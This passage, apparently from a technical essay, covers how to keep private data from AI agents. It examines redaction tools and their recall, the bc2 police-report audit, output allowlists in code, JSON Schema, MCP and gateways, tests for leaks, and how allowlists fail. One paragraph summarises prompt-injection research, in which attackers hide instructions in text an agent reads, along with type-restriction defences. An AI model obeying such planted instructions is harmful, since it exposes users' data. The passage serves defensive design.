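Language settings could explain part of Presidio's result. Vats and colleagues do not state which settings they used, and a detector that worked perfectly in English but found nothing in the other 24 languages would score only about 0.04. However, Presidio also came last in English. Its recall also fell from 0.23 on low-sensitivity items, such as cities and job titles, to 0.07 on high-sensitivity items in the same sample of records. Poor language support could lower both figures but does not readily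 explain the drop. The kind of data is a better explanation, because Presidio scored close to zero on categories such as religion and health, which often have no fixed format or proper name to look for.

Presidio found 23% of items written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

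The other scores also need caution. Much of the Privacy Filter's recall on sensitive items came from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and the filter still did poorly on religion. Vats and colleagues think the language models may have scored higher because the artificial records state health or religion unusually clearly. Newer models may do better, but a recall of 0.77 still means missing almost a quarter of the most sensitive items.

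Presidio did far better when Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 artificial resumes. The resumes contained 900 personal details to remove and 600 harmless terms to keep, such as skills, employers and cities.

| Design | Personal details removed | Harmless terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
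| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Entity model alone for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks were different. The resumes were in English, averaged 523 characters and shared one layout. The personal details were mostly names and contact details. The researchers had added patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, which Presidio lacked in the form they needed, and had given every design the name of the resume's owner to search for. The perfect score for harmless terms depended on a list of words that the model-based designs must never mask as people. Without that list, they would have removed "pallet jack". Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some items in messier text.

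Jathanna also found that patterns alone reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of only 65% on a set of questions to chatbots. Adding named-entity recognition raised the score by 31.5 points. Jathanna chose some of the detection thresholds using the same test data, so the combined score is probably somewhat too high.

### From items to whole records

Regular expressions removed 88.9% of the personal details in the resumes but left some in every resume. Each one included the name of a reference, which the system did not already have, and the patterns missed all 100 of those names.

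Recall counts items, whereas a person is exposed if even one item in the record gets through. If a record has *n* sensitive items and the detector finds each with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole record comes out clean is

P(clean) = *r*ⁿ

If a denylist has a recall of 0.95 and misses items independently, the chance that it catches all 20 sensitive items in a record is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The records in REDACT contain about 24 such items on average, so 20 is not unusually high.

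| Recall per item | Clean records, 5 items each | Clean records, 20 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% |

To clean 95% of records with 20 items each, a detector would need a recall of about 0.997.

Misses are rarely independent. With nine details per resume and a recall of 88.9%, the formula predicts that 35% of the resumes would be clean, but none were, because each resume had exactly one miss. If the same 100 misses had been packed into as few resumes as possible, 12 would have leaked details and 88 would have been clean. The lender therefore can't work out from recall alone how many notes are safe to pass on, and has to count the clean notes directly.

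A single miss does more harm when the value appears many times. If the software replaces Ana Reyes with `PERSON_2` nine times but misses the tenth mention, a reader may be able to work out that `PERSON_2` is Ana Reyes.

### The audit of police reports

Walia and colleagues built bc2, which uses GPT-4.1 to mask race, skin colour and people's names in police reports. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a version of the report that omits these details. To test bc2, the researchers collected real reports from across the United States through public-records requests and selected 1,067 with long, unmasked narratives. They scored each report as a whole, so a single remaining name counted as a failure.

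| Redaction | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, running GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 before the audit | 11.1% |
| bc2 after the audit | 2.1% |

Another language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the checking, and the researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct for its errors. They improved bc2's instructions using the same reports as in the final measurement, so they acknowledge that bc2's measured error rates may be too low. Even before those changes, bc2 left names in about half as many narratives as GABRIEL did.

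The audit found gaps that a developer might not predict. The first instructions did not consistently cover police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, or text in other languages that could suggest someone's ethnicity. Ordinary words are also difficult because "Will" can be a name or a verb and "black" can describe a person or a car. bc2 uses GPT-4.1, the model that found 74% of the high-sensitivity items in REDACT. The two tests had different targets, but the improvement during the audit shows how much a model's performance depends on its instructions.

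Walia and colleagues also asked whether a reader could still guess the arrested person's race after the listed details were removed. They had a language model rate possible clues in 1,445 reports, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and cars. They then trained statistical models on those ratings, leaving out the clues that each redaction standard would remove. The score below is the chance that a model ranks a report about a non-White person above one about a White person from the same county. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

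| Information left in the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction that the state requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redaction, which also removes locations and more physical details | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the county and the alleged offence | 0.529 |

These scores assume perfect redaction, and they come from models rather than prosecutors, who may guess better or worse. Even so, removing every item on the state's list leaves a good deal of information about race. Some of it has to stay, because a prosecutor may need to read a victim's exact words even though they may hint at somebody's background.

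Likewise, a redactor could correctly mask "after surgery" in Miller's note, and the agent would still read that Miller is off work until June.

### Text without fields

Despite these gaps, redaction can remove a witness's name from a police narrative and leave the rest. A field filter must either pass the whole narrative or withhold it, because the name has no separate field. California prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025, and their offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports it processed. Staff may not have noticed or reported every miss, but the alternative, masking the reports by hand, would have been slow and expensive.

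The lender has the same choice with `note`. If the agent needs to know that a relative may co-sign, the allowlist has to include the whole field, which also lets through the surgery and the phone number. Redaction can remove those details and keep the sentence about co-signing.

A content search also doesn't depend on field names, so a phone-number pattern works equally well in a renamed field, an error message or the output of a second tool. In Spoutible's case, a simple pattern could have caught the email addresses at both endpoints.

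Filtering adds relatively little delay when a language model is about to read the text anyway. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, the fastest design that removed every detail took about 13 milliseconds, while the model call that followed took a median of 9,120 milliseconds. The designs that load a model took between 1.4 and 5 seconds to start, but a long-running service only has to do this once.

A greater problem is the loss of meaning. Jathanna used an automatic measure to compare redacted questions with the originals, and similarity was 81.59% with placeholders and 94.85% with realistic false values. But false values are riskier than placeholders for an agent that acts on what it reads, because it might send a text message to an invented number. Jathanna's system keeps an encrypted table of the replacements on the user's device and restores the real values in the answer before the user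 sees it. An agent would also need to restore them before each tool call that uses them.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the detector breaks. Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back to regular expressions if the entity model fails to load, since leaking some names is better than skipping redaction and leaking everything. The lender has a safer option in `get_application`, which is to withhold `note` until the model is running again and still send the agent the rest of the record.

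## How an output allowlist is built and enforced

The lender wants the agent to receive only `name` and `can_afford` from `get_applicant`. It can enforce that list in the database, in the tool's own code, in a check against a schema, or in a gateway between the tool and the agent. Each place handles different data, so the ways to bypass the list depend on where it is enforced.

### Four places to enforce the list

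A database view is a stored query that a program can read like a table. The lender could write one for the agent:

```sql
CREATE VIEW applicant_for_agent AS
SELECT applicant_id, name, rent <= monthly_income / 3.0 AS can_afford
FROM applicants;
```

The database now compares the rent with the income, and the tool receives only the answer and the identifier it needs to find the right row. If the tool's account can read this view but not the `applicants` table, the income never enters the tool's memory, so no bug in the tool can put it into a result. But the view covers only this database, so if `get_applicant` also requests a report from a credit bureau, that report doesn't pass through the view. The protection also disappears if the tool logs in with an account that can read the whole table, perhaps because the same service needs that access for other tasks.

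The tool's code handles all the data, including the bureau's response, and its developer knows what each value means, so the developer can build the result from named values and omit the rest. Data can still leak through an unexpected error, or through a second tool, such as `search_applicants`, whose developer was less careful.

Schema validation compares a finished result with a machine-readable description of its fields and types. The tool's server can run the check before it sends the result, and the agent's application can repeat it when the result arrives. The check covers only the part of the result that the schema describes.

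A gateway is a separate program that relays messages between agents and tools. It can apply one list to many tools, including those that another company wrote and the lender can't change. It works only on finished messages, so it can't check what an approved text field contains unless it also runs a redactor.

| Place | Data it can filter | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Database view | Rows from that database | Data from other services; an account that can read the whole table |
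| Tool's code | Everything the tool handles | Unexpected errors; other tools |
| Schema validation | The structured part of a result | Text, files and errors in the same result |
| Gateway | Every message that passes through it | Tools that the application reaches directly; private details inside approved text |

The lender can use more than one allowlist. If the tool's code applies a list A₁ and a gateway applies a list A₂, the agent receives F ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂, so a field has to be on both lists to get through. A field added to one list by mistake leaks only if the other list has it too. But somebody has to update both lists whenever the agent needs a new field.

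### Copying the approved fields

The function below, which is close to working Python, filters the nested record from `get_application`.

```python
HIDE = object()     # marks a known field that the agent must not receive

RULES = {
    "applicant": {"name": str, "rent": int, "monthly_income": HIDE},
    "last_application": {"date": str, "monthly_income": HIDE},
    "note": HIDE,
}

def copy_approved(value, rule, path="result", reject_unknown=False):
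    if isinstance(rule, dict):                     # an object
        if type(value) is not dict:
            raise Blocked(path)
        unknown = value.keys() - rule.keys()
        if unknown:
            tell_developers(path, unknown)         # names only, no values
            if reject_unknown:
                raise Blocked(path)
        result = {}
        for name, subrule in rule.items():
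            if subrule is HIDE:
                continue
            if name not in value:                  # an approved field is missing
                raise Blocked(f"{path}.{name}")
            result[name] = copy_approved(
                value[name], subrule, f"{path}.{name}", reject_unknown)
        return result

    if isinstance(rule, list):                     # a list; one rule for all items
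        if type(value) is not list:
            raise Blocked(path)
        return [copy_approved(item, rule[0], f"{path}[]", reject_unknown)
                for item in value]

    if type(value) is not rule:                    # a plain value
        raise Blocked(path)
    return value
```

The function starts with an empty object and copies approved values into it. For Jo Miller, it returns the name, the rent and the date of the last application. It never deletes anything from the original, so if a developer forgets a rule, the agent gets too little data instead of too much.

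The type checks matter because a field can keep its name while its contents change. Suppose the database team changes `rent` from 1200 to an object that holds the amount and the payer's bank account number. A filter that checks only names would copy the whole object. This filter requires an integer, so it blocks the response. Type checks protect text fields much less, since any sentence is a valid string.

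### Dropping a field or rejecting the response

When the function encounters an unknown field such as `bank_balance`, it can drop the field and return the rest, or reject the whole response. Both options keep the balance from the agent, so the choice mostly affects whether the tool keeps working and who finds out about the change.

Rejecting responses that contain unknown fields takes more upkeep than dropping those fields. The lender needs only A, the set of approved fields, to drop unknown fields, but it needs U, the set of all fields that somebody has considered, to reject responses that contain them. Without the three `HIDE` entries, a rejecting filter would refuse every response, because `monthly_income` is always there. In the earlier model, where each release adds 20 fields, a rejecting filter would stop the tool after every release until somebody had classified all 20.

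But a new field can change the meaning of an old one. If the lender expands into Canada and the database team adds `currency`, a filter that drops the new field still passes the agent a rent of 1,200, without any indication that the amount is in Canadian dollars. A rejecting filter stops the tool until a person reviews the change.

A missing field is a stronger reason to reject a result, since agents respond more honestly to an explicit error than to data that is missing without notice. The official Python toolkit for MCP rejects such results. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a weather service stops sending the humidity, and the call fails with a general error so that the model doesn't treat an incomplete report as complete.

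The same example shows how a check can leak data. The model gets only the general error, but the server logs a detailed one that quotes the incoming data. If `get_applicant` failed this way, Miller's income could end up in the log. `copy_approved` reports only the path of the field that caused the problem.

For lists, the designer must also decide how the filter handles a single invalid record. If one of 250 records has the wrong type, the filter could drop it and return the other 249. An agent that added up the rents would then report a total that was too low, much like the agent in Kaynar and colleagues' study that summed half the rows. Rejecting the whole list is safer unless the result includes the number of missing records.

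For most tools, a reasonable compromise is to reject missing fields and wrong types everywhere, but reject unknown fields only during testing. In production, the filter can drop unknown fields and alert the developers. The Rails upgrade guide made a similar suggestion about forms. The rules also need a way to mark fields as optional, because some are legitimately absent, such as `last_application` for a first-time applicant.

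### A worked case: HeadlessTracker

Tools can also build their output field by field without a general-purpose function. HeadlessTracker, which the AI agent Hex maintains, works this way, as Hex explained in a June 2026 post.

HeadlessTracker needs an API key, in effect a password, for each cryptocurrency exchange. The code for one exchange takes the key from a vault, signs a request with it and receives a response. It then copies values one at a time into a `Holding`, a type with six fields: an account identifier, a symbol such as "BTC", an asset class, a quantity and, optionally, a price and a value. The key is a local variable that the code building the `Holding` can't reach, so the output contains no key to redact.

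Transactions also have a `metadata` field that can hold anything. Hex fills it with named values too, such as the account type and the equity, and warns against ever using a "spread", a piece of JavaScript and TypeScript syntax that copies every field of an object at once. In the lender's tool, the safe version and the spread would look like this:

```ts
return { name: row.name, can_afford: ok };   // two fields
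return { ...row, can_afford: ok };           // every field in the row
```

Hex writes that once somebody adds a spread, "the whitelist quietly becomes a blacklist". The result is worse than a denylist, because a spread doesn't remove any fields.

The mistake is easy to make because the second line is shorter and TypeScript accepts it. Even if the function's declared return type has only `name` and `can_afford`, the compiler allows extra fields that arrive through a spread. TypeScript also discards its types before the program runs, so nothing removes those fields later. Hex recommends testing for this mistake.

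The post describes a design and reports no attempts to break it. The argument is convincing for the API key, which has no path into the `Holding`, but weaker for text fields like the symbol, which contain whatever the exchange sends. Hex also can't build error messages from named fields, so HeadlessTracker redacts the messages as a second layer of defence.

A team can also require allowlists in its coding rules. *Agent payloads use schema allowlists, not blocklist sanitization*, a published rule for code that serves agents, requires every tool to declare an output schema and return only data that has passed through it. Its example of bad code uses a denylist of internal fields, while its good example passes the data to the `parse` function of Zod, a TypeScript library. By default, `parse` returns a new object with only the fields listed in the schema.

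### Why a schema is not yet an allowlist

JSON Schema, the usual language for describing tool outputs, behaves differently from Zod. A validator for it decides only whether the data is valid, and it normally returns the data unchanged. The lender might write this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "can_afford": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
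  "required": ["name", "can_afford"]
}
```

The schema lists only two fields, but it does not work as an allowlist because the full six-field record, including income, is valid under it. Extra properties are valid by default, according to *object*, a page of the JSON Schema reference. The `properties` keyword checks only the fields it lists. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, 2026), a draft internet standard for the language, specifies that omitting the `additionalProperties` keyword has the same effect on validation as setting it to an empty schema, which accepts anything.

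Adding `"additionalProperties": false` closes the schema, so the full record is now invalid and the validator rejects the whole response. The keyword affects only the object in which it appears, so a schema for `get_application` needs it in the outer object, in `applicant` and in `last_application`. If a developer closes only the outer object, a new field inside `applicant` still passes validation.

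A closed schema can reject valid results when developers combine it with another schema. Suppose several of the lender's tools share a closed schema that permits only `name`, and `get_applicant` combines it with a second schema that adds `can_afford`. The combination rejects every result containing `can_afford`, because `"additionalProperties": false` rejects any field not listed beside it in the same schema. A better fix than just deleting that keyword, which would let unlisted fields through, is to remove it from the shared schema and put `"unevaluatedProperties": false` in the combined one. This allows fields that any of the combined schemas has successfully checked and rejects the rest.

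An outer `unevaluatedProperties` rejects no extra fields if one of the combined schemas explicitly sets `additionalProperties` to true, because every extra field then counts as checked under the rules in Dusseault's draft.

A schema can permit all fields whose names match a regular expression, but the expression may match anywhere in the name. The pattern `rent` would then also admit `parent_income`. Writing it as `^rent$` restricts the match to the field `rent`.

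### What MCP requires of tool output

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server provides the tools, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. Under the specification of July 28, 2026, a tool's output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server "MUST" return structured results that conform to it, and clients "SHOULD" validate them. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so a client's developer can skip validation for a good reason.

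A server can follow the rule and still return too much, because the specification doesn't require the schema to forbid unlisted fields. A sample schema for weather data in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* requires the temperature, conditions and humidity but permits any other field. The same page recommends `"additionalProperties": false`, which forbids unlisted fields, for the inputs of a tool that takes no parameters. The sample schemas that the Python toolkit generates for fixed records also permit extra fields.

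The July version also lets a tool return a list or a single value as its structured result. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for that change, earlier versions accepted only objects, so developers had to wrap a list of forecasts in a container. For a list of applicants, the closing keyword has to go in the schema for each item, because the list itself has no named fields.

Many servers give clients no output schema to check results against. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026), a pair of source-code surveys, examined 22 popular servers in June. Eighteen returned only text, and three returned both text and structured data. The remaining server, Supabase's, defined schemas in its code but dropped them before they reached the client. Some servers passed upstream data through without selecting from it. Notion's, for instance, converted all the data in the upstream response to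 text.

A declared schema doesn't guarantee structured output either. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reports on Apple's forum that a tool in Xcode, Apple's programming software, declared an output schema but returned no structured result. The lender can write strict schemas for its own tools, but it can't assume that anyone else's server has them.

### What the output schema leaves out

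Even if everybody follows a closed schema, it covers only the `structuredContent` part of an MCP result. The result also has a `content` part for text, images, audio and files.

The specification recommends that servers repeat the structured data as text in `content`, because older clients may not read `structuredContent`. The schema doesn't apply to this copy, so `get_applicant` could return two approved fields in the structured part and all six in the text, and the result would still conform.

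This would often matter, because many clients send the text to the model. The client half of *Structured Content vs Content* sorts 19 open-source clients by what they forward when a result has both parts.

| What the client sends to the model | Clients |
|---|---|
| Text only | 10 |
| Structured data only | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

In 15 of the 19, the model would read the text, and in ten of those it would read only the text. Closed-source products differ too. The bug report *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* describes Cursor, a code editor, giving the model an empty result when a tool returned no text. In *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed to the model*, a developer building an app for ChatGPT reported that only the structured part seemed to reach the model. The lender may not know which client an officer will use, so it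 has to filter both parts.

The simplest way to apply an allowlist to both `content` and `structuredContent` is to build them from the same filtered object. In an example for the official TypeScript toolkit, Model Context Protocol developers copy a product's name and price into a new object, then use that object as `structuredContent` and convert it to text for `content`. According to *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, the Go and Python toolkits can generate the text copy, whereas the TypeScript toolkit checks the structured part and leaves the text to the developer.

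Error messages can also carry data past the allowlist. When an MCP tool fails because of a bad argument or a business rule, the server puts an explanation in `content`, and clients should pass it to the model so that it can correct its request. In one of the specification's examples, the message rejects a departure date and includes the current date. A message from the lender's tool might similarly reveal an applicant's income by explaining that a loan of 18,000 is more than four times their income of 4,000. The lender can avoid this by writing a fixed message for each kind of error, such as "The requested loan is above the limit", and sending a general one for everything else.

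Protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, are returned separately from tool results. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), they can have a `data` field of any type, which may contain nested errors from other systems. Clients may also show protocol errors to the model.

A tool can also return a link to a file, or the file itself. If `get_applicant` links to Miller's payslip, the client can fetch the document, and the output schema doesn't apply to its contents. The link's address, name or description could also reveal sensitive information (the address might include a folder named `bankruptcies`, for example). A server can label a file as meant for the user and not the assistant, but this keeps the file out of the model's context only if the client acts on the label.

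| Route | Does the output schema cover it? | How the lender can control it |
|---|---|---|
| `structuredContent` | Yes, if the tool has a schema | Close the schema at every level |
| Text copy in `content` | No | Generate it from the filtered object |
| Tool errors | No | Use fixed messages |
| Protocol errors | No | Remove `data` and use fixed messages |
| Linked or embedded files | No | Permit named kinds of file, or none |
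| `_meta`, for extra metadata | No | Permit named keys |
| Notifications from the server | No | Permit named types and fields |
| Requests for more input | No | Use fixed questions |

Tools can return data through `_meta`, which is easy to forget because the field is meant for protocol information. The server survey found a charting tool that uses it to send the full specification of each chart.

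### Redpanda's data policies

A gateway can cover several of these routes at once. Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, offers one with both kinds of filter. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* explains how a developer attaches a policy to an MCP server and chooses which tools and people it applies to. For each field, the policy can keep the value, mask it or drop the field. The feature is still in preview.

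By default, any field without a rule passes through, which makes the policy a denylist. The "Drop fields without policy" setting turns it into an allowlist, so only fields with an explicit "Keep" pass through.

Rules that mask or drop a field can be strict or "absence-safe". If no field matches a strict rule, the gateway denies the call, so a renamed field causes an error instead of a silent leak. With an absence-safe rule, the gateway lets the rest of the data through even if the field is missing.

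Under Redpanda's August 2026 instructions, every such rule was strict unless the developer marked it otherwise. According to the current page, rules created in the text editor or on the command line are still strict by default, but rules created in the visual form are absence-safe, because a tool may legitimately leave out a field that its schema mentions. A developer who followed the August instructions and now uses the form could wrongly assume that new rules are strict by default.

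Suppose the lender wants to hide `monthly_income`. The three settings handle changes in the data differently:

| Change in the data | Denylist, rule from the form | Denylist, strict rule | Allowlist mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer renames the field to `monthlyIncome` | Income passes | Gateway denies the call | Gateway drops the income |
| The database team adds `annual_bonus` | Bonus passes | Bonus passes | Gateway drops the bonus |
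| One applicant has no `monthly_income` | Rest of the record passes | Gateway denies the call | Approved fields pass |

A strict rule catches the rename but not the new field, because `monthly_income` is still present when the new field is added. A strict rule also can't use a selector like `$..monthly_income`, which finds the income at any depth, including the older copy in `last_application`, because Redpanda requires rules of that kind to be absence-safe. Allowlist mode handles both changes without strict rules.

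When several policies cover a call, the most restrictive treatment applies, so adding a policy can only narrow what a person's agent receives. This stops a colleague from undoing the allowlist with a more generous policy, but it also makes exceptions harder to write. Suppose every officer's agent may see two fields and a manager's agent may also see `rent`. A second policy can't add the extra field for the manager, so the lender has to remove the manager from the first one. Redpanda's policies can name individual people but not groups, so the lender has to list every officer by email address. If nobody added a new officer to the list, no policy would cover that officer, and their agent would receive the full record.

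Redpanda describes its policies as failing closed, and they mostly do. The gateway denies a call if it can't enforce a rule. It also denies the call if a tool with response rules requests more input, because the policy can't check the text of the question. However, a row filter, which removes whole records from a list, does nothing if the list isn't in the location specified in the filter. If the lender used one to hide other branches' applicants and a developer moved the list from `result` to `data`, the filter would stop working without an error. Allowlist mode would still drop the moved list unless a rule kept it.

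The gateway also can't control what happens behind it. Redpanda warns that if a tool accepts database queries, a caller may be able to search on a masked column and learn from the matches which records contain a value. The database view at the start of this section avoids this problem because it has no income column to search.

Designers have to choose how a gateway handles content it can't read, much as they do for an unknown field. Kindo's *MCP API data loss prevention* describes a gateway that, with its filter enabled, rejects content it can't inspect. It also fails the call if the filter is down.

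### Tests that keep the list true

An allowlist can be correct when a developer writes it and stop working after a later change, such as a spread. The most direct test plants a marked dummy field upstream and searches everything that comes out:

1. Replace the database and other services with test versions that return ordinary records plus an extra field, such as `zz_test: "MARK-7f3a91"`, at every level. Put a different mark in each hidden text field, so that a failure shows which field leaked.
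2. Run the tools with the filter off and confirm that the marks appear. If they don't, the dummy data never reached the tools, and a clean result later would mean nothing.
3. Turn the filter on and call every tool that the server advertises. Taking the names from the server brings new tools into the test automatically.
4. Repeat the calls with failures: an upstream error that contains a mark, a field of the wrong type, and a crash in the filter.
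5. Search for the marks in both parts of each result, and in `_meta`, errors, notifications, linked files, logs, traces and the request that the application finally sends to the model.

The last step should also check the filter's own records. MuleSoft's gateway has a filter for personal data, with a mode that forwards the response and writes the detected values to the access log. In MuleSoft's example, the log contains a complete email address and Social Security number. A test that checked only the agent's context would miss the copy in the log.

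A plain text search can miss a mark inside an encoded file, so the test has to decode attachments first. For numbers, the test uses unusual values instead of text marks. If the hidden income is 918,273, the test can search for that figure with and without the comma. That search won't catch `loan_limit`, which would be 3,673,092, so values computed from hidden data need a different kind of test.

Two simpler checks can run with every code change. One compares the field names in each result with the exact approved set, which would catch a spread as soon as the test data contained an unapproved field. The other fails if any object in the output schemas lacks a closing keyword. Redpanda's preview tool lets a developer run a similar check before saving a policy, by adding a dummy field to a sample result and seeing whether it is removed. The preview runs the same code that filters live traffic.

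Tests with fake services can't show whether the live system has the right settings. In some installations, for example, Redpanda's gateway can save policies without enforcing them, and it shows a badge when this is the case. The lender could therefore keep a fictitious applicant in the live database, with marker values in every hidden field, and have a scheduled job look that applicant up through the agent's normal route. The job should run often and reach every copy of the server. Since the protocol's July update, any request can go to any copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so one copy still running an old list could leak data on only some calls.

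## How an allowlist can fail

A tool can pass all of these tests and still give the agent Miller's diagnosis. The tests check that the filter follows its list, but the list may be wrong. It may include a field that contains something private, or a field whose meaning later changes. It may also grow until it allows nearly everything, or be so short that staff work around it. A denylist would do better against some of these failures but not others.

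### Free text in approved fields

An allowlist that approves `note` passes whatever officers type there, and one that approves customers' messages has the same problem. In August 2025 an attacker used a stolen credential to copy the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had, and Cloudflare (2025) found 104 API tokens in the stolen text. The attacker didn't use an agent, but an agent that helped with support cases would need to read the same text, so its allowlist would probably approve the field that held the tokens.

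A reviewer who reads a sample of notes before approving the field can miss medical information. If 1% of all notes were medical, a reviewer who read 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding no medical notes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 20,000 applicants, a 1% rate would mean 200 medical notes.

The lender can limit what a field can contain by giving it a narrower type. The table shows the worst content each rule might let through.

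| Rule for the field | A value it accepts | What the value could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | true | The answer to one question |
| `approved`, `pending` or `refused` | refused | One of three outcomes |
| Whole number from 0 to 20,000 | 4000 | An income that an officer typed in the rent box |
| Any whole number | 4125550142 | A phone number |
| Text of up to 20 characters | breast cancer | A diagnosis |
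| Text of any length | Miller's whole note | Everything in the note |

A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of information in one call. That is one bit for a true-or-false field, about 1.6 bits for three outcomes and about 131 bits for 20 characters of ordinary keyboard text. A length limit reduces how much text can leak, but many diagnoses are short enough to fit within it.

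Restricting data to narrow types blocks planted instructions better than it protects private facts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. One model reads the untrusted text and passes the main agent only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. A single number can't tell the agent to email a record to a stranger, but a long series of numbers could encode a message, so the defence also limits the length of lists. Miller's income is a valid integer that contains no instruction, so a type check would let it through even though the lender wants to hide it.

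Some tasks also need the text itself. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to agents that use websites. On 41 kinds of task in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, the restricted agents solved most of the tasks that unrestricted agents could. They failed when the answer was a piece of text, such as the feature a user had requested. A value of the right type could also be wrong, because an attacker who controlled the text might make the reading model answer "true" instead of "false".

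An open-ended object is harder to control than a note because it can contain any number of fields. Suppose the lender's record has an object called `extra`, where branches store whatever they find useful. A developer might add this line to the rules for `copy_approved`:

```python
"extra": dict
```

The function then checks only that `extra` is an object and copies all of it, including any fields that a branch adds later. The names of those fields can also be private. For example, a field called `cancer_leave` reveals something whether its value is true, false or masked.

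A denylist of field names has the same weakness because it must also pass or remove `note` as a whole. A filter that searches the content can do better. Cloudflare found its 104 tokens by looking for recognisable patterns and unusually random strings, and a similar filter could have masked them before an agent read them. It would be much less reliable for diagnoses, which have no fixed format. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a filter that the security company runs on every string its tools return to agents. It removes invisible characters and web-page code. If text is labelled as a system message, the filter changes the label but keeps the text, because it doesn't check what the words mean.

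The lender can combine the two methods by approving a free-text field only when the agent needs it, and then redacting it. Hansen, in *Your AI database agent should not see every field it can query*, similarly recommends blocking free text unless somebody explicitly approves it.

### When a field keeps its name but changes its meaning

Suppose the lender's allowlist includes a field called `status`, which contains "approved", "pending" or "refused". A year later the complaints team asks for more detail, and the database team starts storing values such as "refused: undisclosed bankruptcy". The field is still on the allowlist, so if the schema requires only a string, the new value passes every check and the agent learns about the bankruptcy.

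If the schema permits only the three original values, it rejects the new one, but it can't detect a change in how people use the old ones. If the fraud team starts to mark suspected fraud as "pending", that word still reaches the agent, and anyone who sees it and knows the new practice can infer the suspicion.

A change of meaning can do great damage even when the data isn't private. In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to its orders, to turn on a feature for a new stock-exchange programme. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the flag had once turned on a trading feature that Knight stopped using in 2003. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so on that server the flag still turned on the old feature. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to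 the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A filter that checked the flag's name and type would not have caught the problem.

Twitter's blue badge used to mark accounts that the company judged active, notable and authentic, but from 2022 people could also get it by paying for a subscription. Engadget's *Twitter stokes confusion as 'verified' drama continues* reports that a White House official told staff the badge would now show only that an account was a paying user. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists the badge among the reasons for the fine, because anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful check.

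Twitter (now X) included a field called `verified` in its account data. In December 2022 it added a second field, `verified_type`, to distinguish the kinds of verification. An allowlist that contained only `verified` would have withheld the new field, which an agent could have used to tell a subscriber from a government account. A denylist would have let the field through.

Versioned approvals can catch some changes of meaning. Instead of approving only a name, the lender records what the field meant when somebody approved it:

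```json
{
  "field": "get_application.status",
  "values": ["approved", "pending", "refused"],
  "meaning": "Outcome of the application, without reasons",
  "definition_version": 7,
  "approved_on": "2026-03-02",
  "expires_on": "2027-03-02"
}
```

The version number refers to the lender's data dictionary, which defines every field. If the database team changes the definition of `status`, the dictionary becomes version 8, and the filter withholds the field until someone approves the new definition.

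This works only if the team updates the dictionary. The lender could instead compute a fingerprint of the code that fills the field and require a new approval whenever the fingerprint changes. That would catch undocumented changes to the code but also raise false alarms about harmless edits. Neither method would detect the fraud team's new use of "pending", because it involved no change to the code or the dictionary.

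The easiest precaution is to add a new field when the database needs to store a new kind of information, rather than reuse an existing one. If the database team puts the reasons in `refusal_reason` and leaves `status` unchanged, the allowlist withholds the new field automatically.

A denylist of field names would not keep the bankruptcy from the agent either, because `status` would not be on it. A content filter might catch the word "bankruptcy" if it had been set up to look for it. A denylist does have an advantage when the agent could misunderstand a field, as with `verified`, because it lets through new fields that explain old ones. An allowlist can match this during testing if it rejects responses with unknown fields, because a person then has to look at `verified_type` before the tool works again.

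### Lists that only grow

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice a mistaken refusal and overlook a mistaken permission, so people correct an allowlist mostly by adding to it. If the list contains a field that no agent has used for two years, everything still works, so nobody asks the developer to remove the field.

In the earlier model, the allowlist admits an average of 0.02 sensitive fields per release by mistake, so if nobody removes any, it contains an average of one after 50 releases. If each approval expires after five releases and developers renew only what the agent still needs, the list contains an average of only 0.1 such fields at any time (0.02 × 5), provided the agent needs none of them for more than five releases.

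Wildcards let an allowlist grow without anyone editing it. To avoid adding fields one at a time, a developer might approve `applicant.*`, which covers every field in the applicant object. If the database team later adds `bank_balance` to that object, the agent receives it at once. The filter still looks like an allowlist, but it approves everything in that object by default.

### The Content Security Policy study

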